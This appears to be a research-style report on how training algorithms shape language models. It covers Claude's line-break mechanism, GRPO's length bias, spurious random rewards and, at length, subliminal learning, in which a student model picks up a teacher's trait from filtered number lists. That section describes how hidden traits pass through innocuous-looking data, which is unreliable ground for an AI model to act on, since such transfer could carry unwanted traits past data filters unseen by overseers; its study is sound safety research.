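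Alexander admits that this comparison is slightly off, because evolution corresponds better to the companies that design AI systems. He prefers to compare next-token prediction itself to predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. He presents the theory as increasingly influential among neuroscientists, but his objection to the inference requires only that a process can select for one thing and produce a mechanism that works by doing another.

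Alexander's best example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model, Claude, predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction, but Claude's method would be hard to guess from that objective. Claude has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that count with the usual line length. A separate internal feature for every possible count would take up about a hundred dimensions, and a single number would be too imprecise. According to Alexander's summary, Claude represents the counts as positions along twisting curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves.

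The example shows that next-token prediction can involve more than shallow word statistics. It doesn't show that Claude reasons, because the geometric mechanism, though elaborate, only counts characters. Better evidence of reasoning comes from tasks that seem to require it, like the new planning problems that Gemini solved, or from research on how models handle several steps internally. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) concludes from such research that models trained only to predict the next token form concepts spanning several tokens and plan ahead.

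People who stress the objective have a good reply, and McCoy and colleagues had already given most of it in 2023. They claim that some things are harder for language models than others, and explicitly don't claim that models can't do the harder ones. When they apply Bayes' rule, they claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if the model did that calculation, though it need not do so internally. They use evolution too, but to explain defects. Humans crave fat because their ancestors rarely had enough of it, and get back pain partly because their spines evolved for walking on four legs. Such weaknesses can reflect what evolution selected for even if people never think about it.

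Alexander seems to accept this. In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, he allows that humans and AIs may differ in important ways because of the prediction tasks that shaped them, so the disagreement is mostly about wording. But McCoy and colleagues do overreach when they urge readers to see a model as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems" and not as a maths problem solver, since it could well be both.

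The cipher results show that a pattern of errors can reveal little about the mechanism behind it. One model might shift every letter correctly most of the time, but sometimes make a mistake and output the nearest familiar word. Another might recognise a few letters and guess a likely sentence that fits them. Both would do better when the answer is a likely sentence, though only the first is really decoding. GPT-4's scores of 51% and 13% are compatible with either. Testing more shifts can help, since a model that had learned the general rule shouldn't fail at a shift of 2 after succeeding at 1 and 3. But finding out what the model does instead requires examining its internal computation, as the Anthropic researchers did for line breaks.

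## A model that picks up a trait from unrelated numbers

In the previous section, a model that had rarely seen a cipher was bad at that cipher, so its errors had a visible connection to the training text. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a behaviour with no such visible connection. They fine-tuned a language model on lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to love owls, and the fine-tuned model began to name owls as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning and proved a theorem that uses the update rule to explain part of it.

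### From a cat prompt to a list of numbers

A teacher model writes the numbers, and a student model trains on them. Both begin as copies of the same model. Researchers usually create the teacher with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They ask it to continue sequences like 378, 232, 489, 550.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure closely in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They kept 10,000 completions that contained only three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tuned the student on these without the cat prompt, then asked it for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each.

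Numbers can still carry meaning. For example, cats are said to have nine lives, and 99 97 116 spells "cat" in a standard computer code for letters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, therefore had another language model remove any sequence with such an association. Their students still answered "cat" 67.7% of the time on average, up from 2.0% before fine-tuning. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, got 91.1%, up from 3.1%. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt. It answered "cat" 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't produce the preference by itself.

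Both groups used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, but with different settings, and Nief and colleagues got 39.0%, up from 9.5%. The effect is real, but its size varies a lot. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

The students learn more than a habit of repeating one word. Blank and colleagues note that a student which prefers cats never says "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. They also trained students on numbers from a teacher told to be a pirate. When asked to describe itself, one of these students began "Aye matey, I be Captain Jack". The effect also occurs when the teacher produces computer code or paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers.

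### Only between copies of the same model

Blank and colleagues tested whether the numbers contained a hidden code for cats that any capable model might learn to read. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher based on OLMo, a different open model, and OLMo students on numbers from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student answered "cat" 1.2% of the time, slightly less than before training. The OLMo student went from 1.5% to 1.7%. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points for students of four other sizes, while it rose by 65.7 points for a student of the same size as the teacher.

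*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a possible exception from recent work, in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of topics. Some of the signal there may be ordinary meaning that any model could pick up. For number sequences, a shared starting point seems close to necessary.

The training algorithm alone does not determine whether the student picks up the trait, because replacing the student's initial weights removes the effect even when the objective, the optimiser and the numbers stay the same.

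### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also built a much smaller version, using the MNIST digits. The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the first ten outputs. The three extra outputs change anyway, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student then trains on unlabelled images of random noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. Its digit outputs receive no training.

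Kitkana and Arora repeated this with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, where chance is 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li and colleagues used a similar network and varied one thing at a time. The student reached 75.16% accuracy when it started with the same initial weights as the teacher, but only 9.52% when it started with different ones. When they froze the hidden layers and trained only the weights leading to the extra outputs, accuracy stayed at 8.37%, the same as before training. When they instead froze the weights leading to the outputs and trained the hidden layers, it reached 73.11%. The student therefore learns to read digits through changes to the hidden layers, which both sets of outputs share.

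### One step towards the teacher

The theorem follows from a short calculation. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by *D*. The Jacobian *J* lists how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. If *D* is small, the teacher's outputs on some input change by about *JD*. The student still has the starting weights, so its error, meaning its outputs minus the teacher's, is about −*JD*.

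With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the student is −*J*ᵀ*JD*. One step of gradient descent with a step size of η therefore changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*JD*. To see whether this is towards the teacher, take the inner product with *D*, which is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart:

$$D \cdot \left(\eta\, J^\top J D\right) = \eta\,(JD)\cdot(JD) = \eta\,\|JD\|^2 \ \ge\ 0$$

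A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. This is true whether the input is a digit, a sequence of numbers or random noise. Language models use a different loss, which puts an extra matrix between *J*ᵀ and *J*, but that matrix can't make the result negative either.

For a network with two weights and one output, let *J* = (1, 2) and *D* = (3, −1). The teacher's first weight rose by 3 and its second fell by 1, so its output rose by 3 − 2 = 1. The student is trained only on this difference in output, not on the teacher's weights. Gradient descent moves the student's weights in the direction (1, 2). The inner product of this direction with *D* is 1, which is positive, so a small step brings the student closer to the teacher overall, even though its second weight rises while the teacher's fell.

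The student also hasn't moved much closer to the teacher. With a step size of 0.2, its weights change by (0.2, 0.4) and its output matches the teacher's exactly, so further training on this input would change nothing. But the distance between the two sets of weights has only fallen from 3.16 to 3.13. With a second input whose *J* is (1, 0), the student could match both outputs only by moving all the way to (3, −1). A student should therefore pick up more from varied inputs.

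If the teacher and student start from different weights, the gap between their weights comes mostly from their starting points rather than from what the teacher learned, and it is too large for the calculation's approximation to hold. The weights of models of different sizes don't correspond to each other.

### What this guarantees about a trait

Moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee that a student acquires the teacher's traits. To connect the two, the theorem assumes that the teacher learned its trait in one small step of gradient descent. *D* then points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so a student that moves in a direction less than 90 degrees from *D* can't weaken the trait, to a first approximation.

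In the example, the teacher's step (3, −1) is the one gradient descent would take to raise the score 3*w*₁ − *w*₂. The student's step (1, 2) raises that score by 1. But the teacher's step also lowered its second weight, and the student's step raises that weight by 2. The guarantee covers the quantity that the teacher's step was meant to improve, but not every other change in the teacher.

It also doesn't set a minimum on the improvement. If training didn't change the teacher's outputs on the chosen inputs, *JD* is zero and the student learns nothing. And a student could acquire another trait more strongly than the intended one.

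That last possibility is common. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities, and measured how much each student's probability rose for each of the 30 possible answers in the category. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. The teacher's preferred answer gained the most in the remaining 25%, far more often than the 1 in 30 expected by chance, and the gains were concentrated among similar traits. A researcher who tested only for emerald would have underestimated how much the student had changed.

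### Does the direction hold for hundreds of steps?

The theorem describes one step from the shared starting point. After that step, the student has new weights and a new Jacobian, and nothing guarantees that the next step also helps.

Kitkana and Arora checked this on the MNIST task. At each step, they calculated the gradient for matching the extra outputs and the gradient for classifying real digits, and compared their directions. The inner product was positive on about 78% of steps. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.0075. That is tiny, but two random directions in a network with about 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of around 0.002 in size, negative as often as positive, so the average over some 300 steps would be almost zero.

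Then they removed the overlap. Whenever the two gradients pointed partly the same way, they subtracted from the matching gradient the part that lay along the digit gradient. The student learned to match the extra outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell from 55.28% to 10.14%. So the small overlap accounted for essentially everything the student had learned about digits. This is strong evidence that the theorem identifies the right mechanism in this network, even beyond the single step it covers. Only reducing the overlap had little effect. A method that reduced it early in training, and had seemed to work on small language models, still left the students with 49% accuracy.

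Li and colleagues approach the same question through the outputs instead of the weights. Their main tool is a kernel, the inner product of the gradients of two outputs, which measures how much a training step on one output changes the other. Suppose the kernel between a digit output and an extra output is 3. When training raises the teacher's digit output, its extra output rises in proportion to 3. The student copies that rise, which raises its own digit output in proportion to 3 × 3 = 9. If the kernel is −3, the teacher's extra output falls and the student copies the fall, but the student's digit output still rises in proportion to 9 because the kernel is multiplied by itself. With many outputs, this square becomes a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, which is the same structure behind the theorem.

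This version makes it easier to see what should strengthen the transfer. Each extra output gives the student more information about the hidden layers, and accuracy rose sharply with more of them, then levelled off at between five and ten. Inputs that activate the hidden layers in many ways should also help, and random noise did work better than real digits. Both results fit the explanation, although the advantage of noise was already known and explaining it was an aim of the paper.

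The kernel account is less secure for longer training. Li and colleagues split the student's progress into three parts: one that always helps, one due to the changing Jacobian, and one due to the teacher's other training examples. They treat the last two as noise that averages out, but don't prove that it does.

Their evidence from language models is also less clear than they suggest. Student models answered "cat" 90.8% of the time after training on number prompts, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions. They interpret this as support for the idea that broader inputs transmit more. But gibberish seems at least as varied as lists of three-digit numbers, so the theory doesn't obviously predict that numbers would transmit more than gibberish.

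Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report a more surprising result in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. When they added random noise to the weights of teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This fits the theorem well, because its derivation requires the two models to start from the same weights but doesn't require those weights to be good.

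### A teacher whose weights never moved

In most of the language-model experiments, the teacher gets its preference from a system prompt, so its weights are exactly the same as the student's. *D* is then zero, and the theorem, read literally, predicts nothing. Cloud and colleagues also used teachers fine-tuned to have a preference, which is the case the theorem describes. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to prefer cats, the effect was weaker. The student reached 19.2% after nine passes through the data, compared with 67.7% after two passes with a prompted teacher.

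Their study suggests a possible replacement for *D*. A language model's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers, and a steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues computed a teacher vector, the average difference between the activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. When they added this vector to the teacher's activations instead of using the prompt, students trained on the numbers it generated still acquired a preference for cats. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector's direction from the teacher's activations, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

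Fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing this shift removed more than half of the student's cat preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports comparable figures for another model, where the student's shift had an average cosine of 0.63 with the teacher's and the student moved 26% of the way.

This makes the theorem more relevant than it first appears. Adding a vector to a layer has the same effect as changing a set of constants inside the model from zero to the values in the vector. If the student could adjust those constants directly, the vector would be *D* and the derivation would apply unchanged. A real student has to produce the shift by changing other weights, so this is an analogy, not a proof. It does explain the odd finding that students also learned steering vectors made of random numbers, because such a vector still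 changes the teacher's constants even though it has no meaning to transmit.

The vectors also help to predict which preferences will transfer. Blank and colleagues steered the original model with the teacher vector for each of 16 animals, and how often it then named the animal predicted how often trained students did (rank correlation 0.75). Neither steering nor subliminal learning ever worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Steering worked for peacocks, but students learned that preference only when training lasted ten epochs instead of two. Researchers can make this prediction before they train any student, but they have to measure the pretrained model to do it, because the training algorithm is the same for peacocks and frogs.

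### Low-rank fine-tuning

Nearly all of these students trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Ordinary "full" fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W*₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and α sets the scale. For a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 12.8 million weights, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 57,344.

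Nief and colleagues found that the LoRA rank had a large effect. A preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and had vanished by rank 256. A preference for owls rose from 10.9% of answers at rank 8 to 21.4% at rank 64, then fell to 2.1% at rank 256. They found no effect with full fine-tuning and concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

Part of that pattern may come from the learning rate. Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate for their experiments, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the best rate depends on the rank, so it tunes the rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning. A preference that disappears at high rank might return with a different learning rate.

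The wording around the task mattered just as much. Qwen's default system prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Students trained under this prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time at rank 32 when the same prompt preceded the question. Without a system prompt, they did so 12.9% of the time, not far above the original 8.9%. When Nief and colleagues switched on the LoRA weights only while the model processed the word "Qwen", most of the effect for cats and eagles remained. The theorem doesn't address such conditions. A preference that appears after one prompt but not another is effectively two different traits, and a training step that improves one needn't improve the other.

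### The trouble with plain gradient descent

Blank and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students with LoRA on the same data, changing only the optimiser, and found that Adam transmitted the cat preference but plain SGD did not. SGD had also made less progress on the numbers, so they adjusted the learning rates until the two had similar final losses, but SGD still did not transmit the preference. This is the reverse of what the theorem suggests, because the theorem is about gradient descent and should work best in experiments that use it.

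They trace the failure to a small share of the LoRA weights with very large gradients. SGD mostly moves these weights, and the weak signal in the others gets lost. Adam rescales the steps to make them more even. To test this explanation, they froze the tenth of the weights for which Adam had chosen the smallest scales, gave the rest one common scale, and trained with SGD. The model picked up the preference. So an update close to plain gradient descent could transmit the trait once the most sensitive weights were frozen.

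These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows the student's progress to be arbitrarily small and covers only one step. But the theorem isn't enough to explain the language-model result, because it applies to gradient descent, which failed, and not to Adam, which succeeded. Adam's rescaling can even reverse the sign of the inner product between the student's step and *D*. If *J* = (3, 1) and *D* = (1, −2), gradient descent moves the student along (3, 1), and the inner product with *D* is 1. The sign-based rule, the idealised Adam from the two-weight classifier, moves it along (1, 1), and the inner product is −1. The guarantee about the trait would still hold if teacher and student rescaled their gradients by the same fixed factors, but Adam's factors depend on the gradients that each model has seen.

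Later experiments put the finding in doubt. Nief and colleagues found that SGD, Muon and Adam all transmitted preferences about equally well. Blank and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce this result even with the same settings. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) then reported that SGD with LoRA works at least as well as Adam for both animals tested, but only at a learning rate several hundred times larger. The need for a larger rate is plausible, since SGD doesn't rescale its updates to make up for small gradients.

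| Experiment | Weights trained | Adam | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | LoRA | Transfer | None, even at matched loss |
| Nief and colleagues | LoRA | Transfer | Similar transfer |
| *Tracing Subliminal Learning* | LoRA | Transfer | At least as strong, once tuned |
| Blank and colleagues | All | None | None |
| *Tracing Subliminal Learning* | All | None at eight learning rates | Some transfer |

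Two of the three groups got SGD to work with LoRA, so the claim that language models need an adaptive optimiser for subliminal learning is probably too strong. A safer claim is that Adam works over a more convenient range of learning rates. Matching the final loss was sensible, but two optimisers can reach the same loss and still produce models that behave differently, as in the volatility networks. The learning rate that gives the right loss also may not be the one that best transmits a trait.

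The last row of the table is closest to what the theorem describes, since training can change all the weights and the optimiser is plain SGD. Under full fine-tuning, SGD had some effect where Adam had none, although the effect was weaker than with LoRA. This result weakens the case for calling subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* cites two other studies that found transfer under full fine-tuning, one with a steered teacher and Adam, and one with far more than the usual 10,000 examples.

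## A division by length and longer wrong answers

The explanation of subliminal learning relies on a theorem, and researchers still disagree about how well that theorem describes real language models. An example from reinforcement learning (RL) needs much less mathematics. When a language model learns to solve maths problems through RL, its answers often get longer as training continues, partly because of a division in the update formula.

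### The growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without fine-tuning it first. During training, R1-Zero's answers kept getting longer while its reasoning improved. It also interrupted its answers more often to recheck its work, which became known as the "aha moment".

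*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek attributed the longer answers to learned habits such as self-reflection, checking and backtracking, and rejects that explanation. The explanation is a natural one, because if a model is rewarded for correct answers and starts to write more, writing more presumably helps. Other groups saw the same growth in their own models and often took it as a sign that RL was teaching the models to reason.

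Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, raised two doubts about this. The first was about the aha moment. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and found that the model already reflected on its own work before any RL. In one answer about Pascal's triangle it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate. That is weak evidence against reflection, because harder questions probably prompt more of it.

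Their second doubt was about GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the RL method DeepSeek had used. They argued that its formula makes wrong answers longer whether or not the extra text helps.

### The formula

For each question, GRPO samples a group of *G* answers from the model and scores them. The optimiser then changes the weights θ to raise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right],\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

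Here *o*ᵢ is one answer, |*o*ᵢ| is its length in tokens and *r*ᵢ is its reward. The ratio ρ is the probability the model now gives to a token, divided by the probability it gave when it sampled the answer, so raising ρ makes the token more likely. The full method also clips ρ to limit how far one batch of answers can move the model. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. Liu and colleagues set β to zero.

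Every token in an answer has the same advantage Â. GRPO calculates it by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, as in the first section, and then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The factor 1/|*o*ᵢ| averages over the tokens of each answer, and 1/*G* averages over the answers.

Liu and colleagues derived the gradient of the expected reward, the quantity that RL is supposed to increase, and found no division by the answer's length or by the standard deviation. They call the distortions caused by adding these divisions the length bias and the difficulty bias, respectively.

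The difficulty bias gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. If only one is right, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so dividing by it multiplies them by about 4. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per question and found that this happened for more than half of the questions in two popular data sets.

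### Four answers to one question

Suppose the model answers a question four times. The right answer has 200 tokens, and the three wrong ones have 100, 400 and 1,000. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The advantage is therefore about 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

The last three columns of the table show how strongly each method pushes on a single token, multiplied by 1,000 for readability. DAPO, a later method based on GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each answer's length. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), the correction Liu and colleagues propose, omits the standard deviation and divides by a constant, here 1,000.

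| Answer | Tokens | Advantage in GRPO | Push per token, GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 1.73 | 8.7 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.58 | −5.8 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.58 | −1.4 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

GRPO penalises each token of the 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of the 100-token one. The other two methods penalise every token in a wrong answer equally, whatever the answer's length.

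Suppose the model has made a fatal mistake by token 100 and is equally likely to stop there or ramble on to token 1,000. The answer will be wrong either way, so training makes whichever choice the model sampled less likely. If the penalties were equal, the two effects would cancel on average, but GRPO's penalty for stopping is ten times as large, so the model learns to ramble.

This effect requires some sign in the text so far that the answer is going wrong. Without one, and if short answers were right as often as long ones, the heavy penalties for short wrong answers would be balanced by equally heavy boosts for short right ones. The division should therefore mostly make wrong answers longer and right ones shorter, without necessarily raising the average length.

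### Training without the two divisions

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, on MATH questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Each answer received a reward of 1 if its final result was correct and 0 otherwise. They then tested both models on five sets of maths problems.

With both methods, the answers got longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO prevented this runaway growth. In the tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. The researchers found a similar difference in length with Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model they had first given extra pretraining on mathematics.

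Mu and colleagues also found that the correction had little effect on accuracy. They took a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason and trained it on only its right answers or only its wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, the correction changed the score from 34.0% to 33.7% with right answers only, and from 35.0% to 33.2% with wrong answers only.

This is one of the better cases in this report for reasoning from the algorithm. The formula implies that length should grow most in wrong answers and that removing the divisions should shorten them, and the experiment confirmed both. The formula explains the overall growth only after the fact, because researchers already knew that answers grew. The experiment was nearly controlled, since it kept the same starting model, questions and reward. Its main weakness is that Dr. GRPO removes two terms at once,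 so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the division by length.

### A bug in the older method

Some groups had seen answers grow longer when they trained with PPO, the older method from which GRPO derives. This looked like evidence against the length bias, because the PPO formula sums over the tokens of an answer without dividing by the answer's length.

But Liu and colleagues read the code of five popular open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found that all five divided by the length anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code. In pretraining, every sequence is packed to the same length, so dividing by it only rescales the loss. Answers in RL vary in length, so the division changes which behaviour training favours.

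The PPO runs are therefore not evidence against the length bias. They also show that you can't always determine the training algorithm from the published formula, even when the algorithm is short and the code is public.

### Right and wrong answers

Samineni and colleagues tracked the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. Their model, again Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned Countdown, a puzzle about combining a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. During training with GRPO, right answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer.

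The researchers compared GRPO with a simpler method, which fine-tunes the model on its own right answers as it produces them. With this method, answer lengths hardly changed, and right and wrong answers stayed about equally long. When they also trained the model to avoid its wrong answers, answers grew longer again. They conclude that longer answers are a side effect of spreading the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens.

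The pattern doesn't fit the length bias perfectly, because the division should make right answers shorter, and they got slightly longer. Wrong answers could also have got longer partly because the model, as it improves, fails mostly on the hardest puzzles, which may take more text to attempt.

The extra length also may not have been wasted. The version that learned only from right answers solved 53.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 65.9% for the version that also learned from wrong ones and 71.4% for GRPO. But in a smaller model, learning only from right answers worked best.

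### The other division

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested the division by the standard deviation on its own, also with Countdown and Qwen2.5-1.5B. With this division, answers lengthened faster and remained longer than without it.

They then repeated the training with the division in place, using only the positive advantages in one run and only the negative ones in another. Answer lengths followed those of the earlier run without the division when only positive advantages were used, and those of the earlier run with it when only negative ones were. Park and colleagues conclude that the penalties alone cause the early growth in length.

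The reward was 0.1 for an answer in the correct format and another 0.9 for a correct solution. Their explanation is that a weak model solves almost nothing at first, so its rewards are all 0 or 0.1 and their standard deviation is tiny. Dividing by it makes the advantages up to 20 times larger. The large penalties lower the probability of every token in the penalised answers, including the token that ends the text. The model then rarely produces that token, so it keeps writing after its final answer.

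Text that comes after the final answer can't have helped the model find it, so this early growth isn't a sign of reasoning. The explanation seems incomplete, though, because the division enlarges positive and negative advantages by the same factor, and it isn't obvious why the penalties should have the larger effect. An optimiser such as Adam would also largely cancel any factor that was the same for every question.

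The effect may also depend on the small reward for formatting. With rewards of only 0 and 1, as in the Dr. GRPO experiment, and four answers per question, dividing by the standard deviation would only about double the advantages. Still, some of the improvement from Dr. GRPO could come from removing this division. The two explanations are compatible, since dividing by length and dividing by the standard deviation both lengthen answers through the penalties for wrong ones.

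Dividing by the standard deviation also reduced the 1.5-billion-weight model's final accuracy on Countdown from 85% to 60%. A model twice as large did about equally well with and without the division.

### The same bias with shorter answers

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) is a later relative of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. Its developers wanted to make training more stable, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In place of ρ it uses

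$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

where *q* is the question and π gives the probability of the whole answer, now and when the model sampled it. The exponent keeps the ratio on a similar scale for short and long answers. But in the gradient it becomes a factor of 1/|*o*ᵢ|, so GSPO has the same length bias.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this bias matters little in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update, but matters a lot in GSPO. GSPO clips whole answers, and with the usual settings it discards more wrong answers than right ones. Its updates therefore come mostly from right answers, where the division favours shorter ones.

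They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text, with each method, changing only the loss function. The model's answers got longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, so someone who knew only that a method divides by length could easily have predicted the wrong direction. To correct the bias, they multiplied each answer's term by its length. With this change, a model with 30 billion weights scored up to 6.9 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME than with GSPO, and one with 7 billion scored up to 2.9 points higher.

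The claim about GRPO is partly right. Balanced contributions would limit the effect on average length, for the same reason that boosts and penalties can cancel in the example of the four answers. But the boosts and penalties cancel only if the model can't tell which answers are going wrong. The wrong answers in the Dr. GRPO experiment were much shorter, which is hard to explain if the two divisions have no important effect.

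The training data can outweigh the bias. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained with GSPO on image-based questions, the answers got shorter. Adding a set of harder maths problems made the answers longer, although the formula was the same. The researchers attribute the increase to the more complex reasoning the maths problems require. If longer attempts succeed more often, any RL method that works will make answers longer.

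### How much of the growth it explains

In small models, the two divisions seem to explain most of the growth in length that continues after the reward has levelled off, and much of the excess length of wrong answers. They don't explain the earlier growth that comes with a rising reward, since Dr. GRPO produced that too. Measuring their share in DeepSeek-R1-Zero would require retraining that model without them, and it is hundreds of times larger than the models in these experiments.

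Models can also write very long answers when training doesn't divide by each answer's length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with no length penalty and with DAPO's averaging, which treats all tokens in a group equally. The model used more than 12,000 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME and got 19.5% right. With a length penalty in the reward, the best version used about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right.

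Nohara and colleagues also looked at the answer each model gave most often to a question. As average length increased, this answer tended to be right on more questions, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped improving or begun to fall. So the reasoning in the additional 5,000 or so tokens still seems to have helped, even though the longer answers were less consistent.

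## Random rewards that improved some models

Unlike the experiments on answer length, which changed a division in GRPO's formula, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept the formula and changed the reward. In the most extreme case, they rewarded answers at random, and one model still improved almost as much as it did when they rewarded correct answers.

That model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. It began with 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. The researchers trained it for 300 steps with each of five rewards:

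| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its final result is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final result | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, the researchers used only questions where the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. They suggest that many of these wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. This can't explain the gains from the coin-toss reward, which ignores the answer. Changing the odds of getting that reward made little difference in the end. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, though a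 chance of zero changed nothing, because every answer then got the same reward.

Llama and OLMo2 models mostly improved little or got worse when trained with random, incorrect or format rewards. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

### Code that nobody runs

Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code. The model had no way to run code, so it wrote a program and then predicted the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

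Most of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from ordinary language to code. After 150 steps of training with random rewards, it got 78 more of the 500 test questions right than before. Shao and colleagues' figures imply that it had switched on 142 questions, where its accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0%, which accounts for 64 of the 78. Accuracy fell slightly on questions where it used code both before and after training.

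The researchers also forced untrained models to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." The last column of the table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
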